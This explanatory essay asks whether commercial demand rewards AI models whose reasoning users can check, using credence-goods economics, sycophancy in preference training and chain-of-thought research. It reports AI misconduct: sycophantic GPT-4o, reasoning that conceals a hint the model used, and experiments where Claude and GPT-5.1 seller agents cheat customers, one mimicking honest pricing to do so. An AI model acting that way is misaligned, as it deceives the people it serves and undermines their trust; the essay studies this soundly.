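# Does commercial demand reward AI models whose reasoning users can check?

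## What is legible reasoning, and how could a market select for it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, as chatbots for the public and as services that other firms build into their own software. Often the buyer cannot tell whether an answer is right. Someone who asks a chatbot how much tax they owe usually does not know the rules, and may never learn whether the figure was correct (economists call such a product a credence good). Legible reasoning, which a reader can easily follow and check, would help buyers judge an answer, but an answer can also persuade them just by sounding right. Whether the market rewards legible reasoning or persuasive answers depends on what buyers notice and pay for, and on what the companies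 measure when they train their models and decide which to release.

### Legibility, faithfulness and persuasive fluency

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning or an answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers have not settled on one definition. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call reasoning legible if a person with the same language skills as the user can follow it. On their scale of 0 to 4, an argument can score 4 even if it is confused and full of dead ends, but it scores 0 if it is in a language other than the user's, however clear it is.

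Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ask for more. Their definition comes from a training game between a model that writes solutions and a weaker one that checks them. Let h(x) be the model's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) the checker's verdict on a proposed solution z, where 1 means "correct" and 0 means "incorrect". The model is legible to the checker if two conditions hold:

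- Completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every incorrect solution z that a model of the same family could write, v(x, z) = 0.

No real reader meets both conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for a checker that accepts most good solutions and is hard to fool with bad ones. The soundness condition matters most to a buyer, because a reader can follow every sentence of a smooth explanation without noticing a gap in its argument.

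Legibility also depends on the reader's skill and on how much time and money they have to check whether an answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school mathematics problem. With an hour per solution, the same people would presumably have caught more errors.

Results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that lets users read all of its reasoning, show how much measured legibility depends on the reader and the yardstick. Emmons and colleagues used an AI grader, which gave R1's reasoning 99.2% for legibility on hard problems that the model had solved. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested four versions of the reasoning behind simple questions about dates, each with a separate group of 25 people. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers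 of R1's original text gave a median rating of 3.46 out of 5. Short summaries of the same text got 4.54, and traces built only from the relevant facts got 4.84. The tasks differed, so the figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, the AI grader was instructed to overlook length and wrong turns, while the human readers had to work through both.

Faithfulness is a separate property. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, since an explanation can be coherent and persuasive and still leave out the computations that led to the output. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem, in which a model wrote twice that it might have made an error and should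 look again. The two steps look equally important on the page. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first step made no difference, but the second, in which the model caught a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The paper also cites earlier tests in which models took their answer from a hint in the question and never mentioned the hint.

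A buyer can often do without faithfulness. If the calculation a model shows is correct, it does not matter whether the model reached its answer that way, and Kirchner and colleagues define legibility without reference to how the model reasoned. Faithfulness matters more when the buyer is paying mostly for the reasons, as when a company asks a model why it ranked one job applicant above another. There may be no independent fact to check the ranking against.

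Legible reasoning competes with persuasive fluency, the polish, confidence and agreement that make an answer convincing whether or not it is right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) illustrates the harm this can do with a doctor who accepts a medical system's plausible explanation without checking it and gives the patient the wrong treatment.

### Three things a user might read

Many current models write their reasoning before they answer. This raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the first of three texts that might be legible. The second is the reasoning summary, a shorter, rewritten account that the company shows to users. The third is the final answer, with any evidence that accompanies it, such as sources, a proof or software test results.

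Users of the leading commercial models mostly don't see the raw reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, programs that call its Claude models directly never receive it. A different model writes a summary, which developers get on the newer models only if they ask for it. They pay for the full reasoning either way. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their comparison because only summaries were available, and a summary written afterwards is not the text that the model used to reach its answer.

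According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, R1 and some other models often mix nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning and then write a coherent answer. A customer who judged R1 by its answers would not know that its reasoning was hard to read.

### One tax question, answered three ways

Under an invented tax rule, "a person who works from home may deduct 4 crowns per square metre of workroom, up to 30 square metres, for each full month of use." A user moved into a 36-square-metre workroom on 10 March, worked there until the end of December, and asks a chatbot how much to deduct.

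The first possible answer is just a figure, 1,440 crowns. The second gives the same figure with a confident explanation. It congratulates the user on setting up a proper workroom, says the law is generous to people who work from home, and says the deduction is based on the size of the room and the ten months of use. The third quotes the rule, names and links to the section of the tax code, and shows the calculation: 30 square metres × 4 crowns × 9 full months = 1,080 crowns.

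The third answer is right. The other two ignore the 30-square-metre limit and count March as a full month (36 × 4 × 10 = 1,440). But the second may well please the user most, because it gives a bigger deduction, compliments the user and shows no arithmetic. The third takes a minute or two to check. If it had wrongly used ten months, the words "full month" would have appeared next to the mistake, and the user might have noticed it. The user still has to open the link to confirm that the quotation is real and the rule is still in force. An accountant who knows the rule by heart could check even the bare answer in seconds.

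The second answer might not be the most popular. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, participants gave the highest clarity ratings to traces built from the relevant facts, which most resemble the third answer. But the participants didn't have to find a mistake, and they weren't offered a more flattering alternative.

The model might write several pages of raw reasoning before giving any of these answers, in which it tries ten months, considers the limit and revises its answer. The summary might read, "Worked out the months of use and applied the monthly rate." That is easy to follow, but it would fit the wrong figure as well as the right one.

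### How companies make and sell a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response.

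The last of these draws on preference data, which are records of the answer people chose out of two, or of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Developers commonly use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will like. In the standard version it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

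Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the congratulatory tax answer to the one that quotes the rule, and their votes don't record whether anyone checked the sum. A reward model that fits those votes will score the congratulatory answer about 0.4 higher, and a chatbot trained with that reward model will gradually give more answers like it.

Before a full release, companies also run A/B tests, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests can mislead, as in April 2025, when one favoured a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that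 such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

The money comes from several kinds of customer. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees from developers whose software calls the models through an application programming interface (API), and advertising, which reached a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days of launch. These customers may want different things. Subscribers have to feel each month that the service is worth the fee. Advertising pays only if people keep coming back, whether or not they check the answers.

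### Four channels from demand to legibility

A market could select for legible reasoning most directly through what users buy and return to. This works only if users notice that one product is easier to check and then stay with it or switch to it. Users also get poor feedback. The person who claimed 1,440 crowns may get a letter from the tax office a year later, or never, and by then may not connect it with the chatbot.

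Preference data form a second channel. Because votes go straight into training, this channel works even if nobody cancels a subscription. The votes mostly affect the final answer, because that is what people compare. Raw reasoning that voters never see can change only as a side effect.

Third, companies can gain from secrecy or speed. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the text, a practice known as distillation, and objected as a developer who builds on such models. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving out the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. These pressures affect the raw reasoning and the summary but have little effect on the evidence in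 the answer, because the answer can still quote the tax rule when the company hides all of the model's reasoning.

Professional buyers are the fourth channel. A law firm or a bank is accountable for its mistakes and, unlike a person with a monthly subscription, can require sources, tests or records by contract. It may also employ people who know how to check, so checking takes less effort.

Customer demand for checkable reasoning is different from a developer's wish to monitor its own model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, including cheating and deception, from what the observer can see of it. Raw reasoning is valuable for that purpose, and its faithfulness matters a great deal. OpenAI found that it could make monitoring easier by running a smaller model for longer, though this took more computing and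 slightly lowered capability. A developer might accept that tradeoff for safety even if no customer had asked for it. The taxpayer wants to know whether 1,080 is right and doesn't need to see the model's raw reasoning. Only the taxpayer's wish is ordinary product demand. A company that runs AI agents built on somebody else's model falls in between, because it may want to monitor them and is also a paying customer.

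### What would count as evidence

A market selects for legibility if models gain sales, or more influence on training, because people can check their reasoning. A test of this has to compare models with roughly equal accuracy, price and speed, or the effects of those factors could be mistaken for an effect of legibility.

| Channel | Selection for legibility | Selection against | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
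| What users buy and return to | Users with checkable answers renew or return more often | Users leave for more fluent or flattering products | A test large enough to detect a difference finds none |
| Preference data | Voters favour checkable answers, and models trained on the votes become easier to check | Voters favour convincing answers even when they are wrong, and trained models become harder to check | Votes follow other qualities, and checkability stays put |
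| Secrecy and speed | Companies that hide reasoning lose customers and reverse course | Companies gain by hiding or shortening reasoning, and customers stay | Hiding it affects neither costs nor sales |
| Professional requirements | Buyers pay extra for evidence or refuse to buy without it | Buyers give up evidence to get faster or cheaper work | Sellers with and without evidence win the same business at the same price |

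A model's legibility alone is weak evidence that the market selected for it. Emmons and colleagues scored the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99.8% for legibility, and they distinguish it from the summarised reasoning that users see. Customers can hardly have selected for the clarity of text they were not shown. That clarity probably came from how the model learned to write and reason, and it could fade without any customer noticing.

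## What does the economics of credence goods predict?

Customers can reward quality only if they find out about it, and economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good before they pay. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example. With an experience good, such as wine, buyers learn the quality by using it. Phillip Nelson wrote about these two types in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner drives away in a working car but can't tell whether it needed the new part.

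The same chatbot can be a search good, an experience good and a credence good. Users can see its price and speed almost at once, and a programmer can often learn whether its code works by running it, but its tax advice is a credence good. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) argues that this mixture pushes companies to compete on speed, convenience and price, because users notice those and often can't judge reliability.

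Some evidence from older markets suggests that buyers' ignorance harms them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may also be healthier, so ignorance may not explain the whole gap. The paper also mentions a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

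### When markets keep experts honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer asked when competition alone prevents this kind of cheating. In their model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem, and only an expert can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a major problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one to someone with a minor problem (overtreatment), or billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging).

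The following example uses the same numbers as later experiments. The minor treatment costs the expert 2, and the major treatment costs 6. Major and minor problems are equally likely, and solving either is worth 10 to the customer. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Several experts compete, and prices are whole numbers.

Without any rules, an expert earns most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Customers expect this, and because they have a 50% chance of a solution worth 10, they will pay no more than 3. Competition pushes the price down to that level. The customer gains 2 on average and the expert gains 1, but major problems are left unsolved.

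Now suppose the expert is liable and so must solve the problem. Treatment costs 4 on average, competition brings the price to 5, and the customer gains 5. The expert still claims every problem is major, but this no longer matters, because customers look only at the higher price and competition keeps it low.

Verifiability produces the same gain in a different way. The customer can see and prove which treatment the expert provided, so the expert can't overcharge. The expert could still recommend the wrong treatment, and will if one treatment is more profitable than the other. But at prices of 3 and 7, the expert makes a profit of 1 on either treatment. Customers who see equal markups know that the expert has no reason to mislead them, and they avoid experts with any other prices. This result assumes that experts are honest when they gain nothing by cheating.

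Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market prevents harmful cheating at no cost under three conditions: customers are alike, they buy treatment from the expert who diagnosed them, and either liability or verifiability holds. When customers differ, an expert with market power may give some groups poor advice. When customers can easily take a diagnosis elsewhere, experts may specialise in one treatment, and customers pay for several diagnoses. When neither liability nor verifiability holds, experts undertreat.

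Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, instead model customers who differ in how patient they are and how hard they find it to search. Experts can't see these differences. They find that fraud occurs in every equilibrium, meaning every state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Chatbot users differ in what they know and how long they will look for a better answer, so the assumption of identical customers is hard to defend for AI.

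### Where an AI answer fits the model

An AI company decides how much computing to spend on an answer, and the user usually can't tell whether a difficult question got enough. A quick answer to a question that needed careful work resembles undertreatment. A monthly subscription strengthens the incentive to undertreat, because the fee stays the same while extra computing reduces the company's profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a fixed price works well when the expert is liable for bad results. Without liability, an expert paid a fixed price profits most from the cheapest treatment. A company that wants subscribers to renew has some reason not to undertreat, but only to the extent that they notice the difference.

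Overcharging has a counterpart too. Developers who pay for raw reasoning that they never see have to trust the bill.

The comparison with AI fails when the seller doesn't know that an answer is wrong. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the expert always makes the right diagnosis, and they deliberately leave out differences in diagnostic skill. But a chatbot can give the wrong tax figure without anyone at the company knowing. Equal markups wouldn't prevent that error, because nobody chose to cheat. For AI, the more important question is often whether a company earns enough from accuracy to invest in it.

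Buyers also differ from those in the repair model, where an undertreated customer finds that the car still doesn't start. A taxpayer who gets a wrong figure from a chatbot may not notice, and so has no reason to complain or sue. But chatbot users aren't tied to the first expert they consult. They can ask a second model the same question in seconds, although both may make the same mistake.

Verifiability is also weaker than legibility. A mechanic who hands over the old part proves that he replaced it, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part learns whether the job was necessary. Similarly, a complete record of a model's computing would show the taxpayer that the company did the work, but not whether 1,080 crowns was right. The quoted rule and the calculation let the taxpayer check that figure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence-good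 problem. Legible evidence can bring an ordinary user closer to that position, if the user has the skill to check it and does so.

### Why good sellers might reveal their quality anyway

One argument suggests that none of this needs a rule. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reasoned that good sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily and that buyers will assume sellers who stay silent offer lower quality.

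Suppose ten AI companies each have a different reliability score from 1 to 10, and each can prove its score for free. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If none of the companies publishes its score, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so the company with a 10 gains by publishing. The average among the rest then drops to 5, so the company with a 9 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the company with a 1 hasn't published, and buyers can infer its score.

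The argument holds only if disclosure is truthful and costs little or nothing, and if buyers understand what is disclosed and become suspicious when nothing is. Zhang and colleagues cite Fishman and Hagerty, who showed in 2003 that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers don't understand it, and that making it compulsory can then leave people better off. They also cite Board's 2009 finding that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

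The chain can break when few buyers understand the scores. If only one buyer in five understands them and the others ignore both scores and silence, publishing raises what buyers would pay the company with a 10 by an average of only 0.9, down from 4.5 when every buyer understood. If publishing costs 1 per customer, perhaps because careful evidence makes answers slower, even that company does not publish. Buyers who understand scores then learn nothing from a company's silence, because every company is silent.

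AI companies also have other reasons to hide a model's reasoning, such as keeping rivals from copying it. A company whose model reasons very well has more to protect, so a buyer can't safely conclude that hidden reasoning is bad.

### A market with two AI companies

Zhang and colleagues turn this problem into a model of competition. Two companies first choose between a basic model and a more reliable one. A company with the reliable model then decides how much to spend on certification, meaning any truthful evidence of quality, such as an outside audit. Finally, both set prices. The model uses these quantities:

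- v is what a user gains from the reliable model's fewer errors.
- ℓ is the inconvenience of its slower answers.
- c is the extra cost of serving each user, and F is the fixed cost of developing it.
- λ is the share of users who can recognise that it is more reliable.
- t measures how strongly users prefer one company for other reasons, such as a familiar interface.

Everyone notices slower answers, but only a share λ of users recognises the benefit. When one company upgrades and the other doesn't, the average user therefore sees an advantage of

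Δ = λv − ℓ.

To find the market shares, Zhang and colleagues place users evenly along a line with one company at each end. The further a user is from a company, the less that company suits them. Somewhere along the line, not necessarily in the middle, is a user who finds both offers equally good. Everyone on one side of that user buys from one company, and everyone on the other side buys from its rival. If the reliable model costs p_H and the basic one p_L, the upgraded company's share is

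s = 1/2 + (Δ − p_H + p_L) / 2t.

Each company then picks its most profitable price, given the other's price. The results are

p_H = t + (Δ + 2c)/3 and p_L = t + (c − Δ)/3,

which give the upgraded company a share of (3t + Δ − c)/6t and a profit of

(3t + Δ − c)² / 18t − F.

If neither company upgrades, they split the market and each earns t/2. An upgrade can therefore pay only if Δ is greater than c, or equivalently if λv is greater than ℓ + c. The benefit that users recognise must exceed the combined cost of the delay and the extra running cost by enough to cover F.

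If t = 1, v = 1, c = 0.3 and ℓ = 0.2, with no spending on certification, the reliable model is worth 0.5 per user after its delay and running cost. Whether anyone develops it depends heavily on λ.

| | 20% of users recognise reliability | 80% recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived advantage, Δ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Price of reliable and basic model | 1.20 and 1.10 | 1.40 and 0.90 |
| Upgraded company's market share | 45% | 55% |
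| Its profit before fixed cost | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Its profit without upgrading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upgrade pays if F is below | never | 0.105 |
| Upgrade benefits society if F is below | 0.2225 | 0.2725 |

At λ = 0.2, the company would lose money by upgrading even if development were free. The break-even point is 50%. At the same λ, the upgraded company wins 85% of users who recognise reliability but only 35% of the rest, who see a slower and more expensive product.

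The last row of the table shows what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap. When λ is 0.8 and F is 0.2, neither company upgrades, although one upgrade would raise the total gains to users and companies by 0.0725. Users who can't recognise reliability won't pay for it, even though they would benefit from fewer errors.

Users' limited understanding, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the trap, is only part of the cause. Better understanding makes the trap much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. With the same numbers and λ = 1, a company upgrades only if F is below about 0.181, although upgrading benefits society as long as F is below about 0.285. The gap remains because competition passes some of the benefit on to users, so the company never collects all of it.

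A second company's decision is slightly different because its rival has already upgraded. With λ = 0.8, it earns 0.405 if it keeps the basic model and 0.5 − F if it upgrades too, so it upgrades when F is below 0.095. When F is between 0.095 and 0.105, the market supports one reliable company and one cheap one. That range is very narrow, so the market won't necessarily have a premium tier for careful buyers.

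### Certification, minimum standards and liability

In the full model, a company can pay for certification to raise λ, the share of users who understand. Certification effort x raises this share from λ₀ to λ₀ + ρx and costs kx²/2. If λ₀ is 0.2 and ρ and k are both 1, the best level of certification is x ≈ 0.34, which raises the share to about 54%. After paying for certification, the company earns 0.456, less than the 0.5 it earns with the basic AI model. So it neither upgrades nor certifies, even though certification in this example is truthful and quite effective.

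Standard tests and publicly funded comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues suggest, could change that. They would raise λ₀ for the whole market and make a company's own evidence easier to understand, but they work only if buyers use them.

A minimum standard bans the basic model regardless of what buyers do, so both companies pay F and the total gain is v − ℓ − c − 2F. With the numbers above, this is 0.5 − 2F, which is positive for any λ if F is below 0.25. But a standard also takes fast, cheap models away from people who are brainstorming or can easily check the result. Zhang and colleagues favour standards for uses where almost every mistake is serious, as in medicine.

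Liability makes the basic model more expensive to sell. If the reliable model saves a company md in expected payments per user, the model's extra cost falls from c to c − md. Here d is the harm the reliable model avoids, and m sets how much of that harm the company has to pay for. At λ = 0.2, upgrading can be profitable only if md exceeds 0.3. If md is 0.5, a company earns 0.569 before the fixed cost F if it upgrades, and it upgrades when F is below 0.069. Liability can make upgrading profitable even if no user understands reliability, but md then has to exceed 0.5.

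Liability always makes a market with two basic models harder to sustain, but it can make the middle case, with one reliable and one basic model, either easier or harder to sustain. Zhang and colleagues also warn that heavy liability could keep new companies out or make chatbots refuse too many requests, and that it is often hard to prove which provider caused a harm. They propose reducing liability for companies that pass an audit, which would give companies a reason to produce evidence even when few customers read it. In the taxpayer's case, liability does little if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

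### When legibility itself changes what buyers see

The model is about how reliable answers are, which is separate from their legibility, or how easily users can check them. But legibility fits into the model as one of the things that raise λ. If an answer quotes its source and shows the calculation, more users can tell that it came from the better model.

If legibility works like certification, it is profitable only when companies differ in reliability. In the economic model, two equally reliable companies gain nothing from certification, so they would gain nothing from legible answers either. If one company's model is less reliable, that company would lose from legible answers because they would make the two models easier to compare.

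Legibility can also make answers slower or longer to read, which adds to ℓ. With v = 1, a format that lets another 10% of users recognise reliability raises the perceived advantage by 0.1. If it also inconveniences the average user by more than 0.1, the company is better off without it. As models become equally reliable, v shrinks, so a smaller inconvenience is enough to outweigh the benefit of legibility to the company.

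This leaves out the more direct benefit that a user who can check an answer may catch a mistake before acting on it. A legible model can therefore be worth more than an equally accurate one that is hard to check. Buyers who know this might pay for legibility itself, even when all companies are equally reliable. How much they would pay depends on how often they check and how much harm a mistake would do.

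The model also favours the reliable company by assuming that users who can't judge reliability are neutral about it, when they might be drawn to a confident, polished answer. If these users value the basic model's smoother style at 0.2, the perceived advantage becomes λv − ℓ − 0.2(1 − λ), and the share of users who must recognise reliability for an upgrade to be profitable rises from 50% to about 58%. Persuasive fluency therefore gives the less reliable company an advantage beyond the one it gets from users' poor information.

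### Who gains when checking gets cheaper

*Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) shows that when a seller has no competitors, buyers can be better off if checking is not as cheap as possible. In Kim's model, the seller is an expert who sets prices for a minor and a major treatment, learns which problem the customer has, and recommends a treatment. The customer can then pay to check the recommendation, choosing how thoroughly, before accepting or refusing it. The expert has to fix the problem but may claim that a minor one is major.

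In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of customers have a major problem. Fixing it is worth 5 to them and costs the expert 4. Fixing a minor problem is worth 3 and costs 1. A customer who doesn't know which problem they have values treatment at 3.5 on average, so any price that covers the cost of fixing a major problem looks too high.

If checking is free, the expert has nothing to gain by lying and is honest. But the expert also charges the full 5 or 3 and earns 1.75 on average, and the customer gains nothing. If checking is impossible, customers protect themselves by refusing half of the expensive recommendations at random, so some with major problems are never treated. A lie then earns 4 half of the time, which on average equals the certain 2 from honesty. The expert stays honest and earns 1.625 on average, and customers again gain nothing.

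Customers do better at costs in between. They can refuse a high price instead of paying to investigate it, so the expert lowers the price enough to make checking worthwhile. When the unit cost of checking is 0.1, the expert charges about 4.83 for the major treatment. The expert also has to lie occasionally, because customers wouldn't pay to check someone they knew was always honest. Across the costs that Kim tries, the customer's largest gain is about 0.05, out of a total of 1.75 available.

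For legibility, the expert's profit matters more than that small gain, and it gives the most encouraging result in this part of economics. In the example, profit rises steadily from 1.625 towards 1.75 as checking gets cheaper, because customers accept more of the expensive treatments they need. A seller with no competitors would therefore gain by making its advice easy to check, though customers might not share in the benefit.

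Kim's model applies only loosely to chatbots. It assumes that the expert always knows the right answer, all customers are alike, and the price depends on the recommendation. A chatbot subscriber pays the same fee whatever the answer is, so there is no expensive recommendation to discount. Kim considers AI as a cheap second opinion on doctors and mechanics, and concludes that such tools should help both experts and customers unless checking becomes completely free. If sellers competed, customers would probably keep more of the gains.

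### What happens when AI plays the expert

Alexander Erlei has tested the theory with AI models as sellers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), four sellers competed once for four customers, with the costs and values given earlier. The sellers were either people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and the market had no rules, verifiability or liability.

When Claude played both the customers and the sellers, Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of rule and instructions. Every customer approached a seller when sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. Sellers set prices too high, and customers expected them to cheat. The customers were mostly right, since Claude cheated whenever it could unless Erlei told it to care about fairness or the total payoff.

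People did better in an experiment with about 300 participants on each side, where two thirds of customers approached a seller when there were no rules and about 80% did under liability. Roughly 30% of sellers planned to cheat at least one customer, far fewer than if sellers had acted only in their own interest. Total income was 61% of the maximum with no rules, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. The difference between verifiability and no rules was not statistically significant, so verifiability raised income much less than theory predicts.

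About 600 more people then acted as customers of Claude, which Erlei had told to maximise the seller's payoff. Without rules, only 44% to 50% of them approached it, and the market reached 37% or 38% of its potential. Groups of four customers earned 3.6 in total from the basic version of Claude, less than the 7.4 they earned from human sellers and the 6.4 they would have earned by staying away. With liability, the market reached 84% of its potential, but Claude kept much more of the gain than human sellers did, earning 12.4 per group against their 5.2.

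One version of Claude had seen data from the human markets. Under verifiability, it set prices of 4 and 8, the equal markups that should indicate an honest seller. It attracted as many customers as human sellers did, then gave every customer the cheap treatment. Equal markups remove the reason to cheat but don't prevent cheating, so a dishonest seller could easily copy the prices that customers took as a sign of honesty.

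In the last part of the study, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, and most did. Some of the 610 new customers could see that goal when they made their choices, and others couldn't. With no other rules in place, showing the goal raised the share of customers who approached a seller from 66% to 80%, and efficiency from 52% to 74%. The share of sellers choosing a version of Claude that served only the seller fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

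So customers did reward disclosure when they could use it, but the conditions were unusually good. The goal took one sentence to state, anyone could understand it, and the experimenter guaranteed that it was stated truthfully, which puts λ close to 1. Erlei points out that outside the laboratory, every seller would claim to have the customer's interests at heart. Sellers also had a reason to prefer secrecy, because with no rules they earned most when Claude served only them and customers couldn't see this.

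In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both customers and sellers. The same agents met for 16 rounds, and each condition had 15 simulated markets. In some markets, customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so a seller could build a reputation. They compared the results with the human experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. Each cell below gives the share of major problems that sellers undertreated, followed by efficiency, where 0% means the market did no better than if everyone had stayed out of it.

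| Sellers | Neither | Reputation only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73%, 13% | 64%, 14% | 53%, 34% | 36%, 46% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 100%, 47% | 87%, 78% | 100%, 9% | 99%, 50% |
| GPT-5.1 maximising its own payoff | 100%, 50% | 100%, 19% | 97%, 20% | 100%, 35% |
| GPT-5.1 maximising the total payoff | 6%, 87% | 3%, 85% | 3%, 95% | 13%, 84% |

Verifiability and reputation together halved undertreatment among people but barely changed it among GPT-5.1 agents, except that reputation alone had a modest effect on sellers with no stated goal. Customer agents focused on low prices and ignored the markups that showed which treatment a seller preferred. Once prices had fallen, nearly all of them bought, and they kept buying from sellers who cheated them.

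Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability and reputation have ambiguous effects on efficiency, but much of the large variation in the table seems to come from chance differences in how many customers had minor problems. Each customer was meant to have a 50% chance of a minor problem. For sellers with no stated goal, however, the reported prices and payoffs imply that about 63% of those who bought had a minor problem in the market with neither rule, and only about 40% in the market with verifiability alone. Sellers who always give the cheap treatment do well in the first market and badly in the second. With an even mix of problems and the same behaviour, efficiency would have been about 25% with neither rule and 31% with verifiability, a slight improvement. The apparent harm from reputation among self-interested sellers, a fall in efficiency from 50% to 19%, also disappears with an even mix.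 The undertreatment rates are better evidence because they don't depend on this mix.

The sellers' instructions mattered far more than either rule. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff rarely undertreated anyone, but they charged so little that they lost money on average unless treatments were verifiable. With verifiable treatments, they earned only about 0.3 or 0.4 per round, less than the self-interested sellers made by cheating.

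## Do users check answers, and does visible reasoning help them?

In Zhang, Li and Bao's two-company model, a more reliable AI model is profitable only if enough users can tell that it is more reliable. Users can learn this by checking answers, but checking takes time and skill, and they often have good reason not to do it.

### When a check is worth the trouble

A user gains by checking an answer when

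p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the checking cost. This assumes that a check always finds the mistake and that the user can then avoid the whole loss.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone plans is cheaper. The answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and choosing the wrong plan would cost $20, so an unchecked answer costs the user $1 on average. If looking up the prices takes $2 worth of time, the user is better off trusting the chatbot. If the chatbot lists the prices and links to them, checking might take only $0.50 worth of time, which makes it worthwhile. But if a better model cuts the chance of error to 1%, the average loss falls to $0.20, and even the quicker check is no longer worthwhile.

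| Chance of error and possible loss | Average cost to the user if a check costs $2 | Average cost if a check costs $0.50 | Value of the cheaper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, $20 | $1.00, without checking | $0.50, with checking | $0.50 |
| 1%, $20 | $0.20, without checking | $0.20, without checking | $0 |
| 1%, $500 | $2.00, with checking | $0.50, with checking | $1.50 |

More accurate models can therefore weaken demand for legibility. For the person choosing a phone plan, a hard-to-check model that is wrong 1% of the time costs $0.20 per answer, while an easy-to-check model that is wrong 5% of the time costs $0.50. This user would choose the more accurate model and then have no use for a cheaper check.

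The last row of the table shows why demand might not disappear. People tend to give better models more important work, which raises L. With a 1% chance of error and a $0.50 check, checking pays once a mistake would cost more than $50. Demand for legibility would then move from everyday questions to work where mistakes are expensive, and total demand would depend on whether the stakes grow faster than the error rate falls.

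Users also have to guess how often the model is wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% will skip a check that would have saved $0.50 on average. Visible reasoning can make checking easier, but it can also make the answer look more reliable, so that users see less need to check.

### What users do in conversation

Records of real conversations give some idea of how often people question an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. They date from 2025 or earlier and come from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people shared publicly, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers collect.

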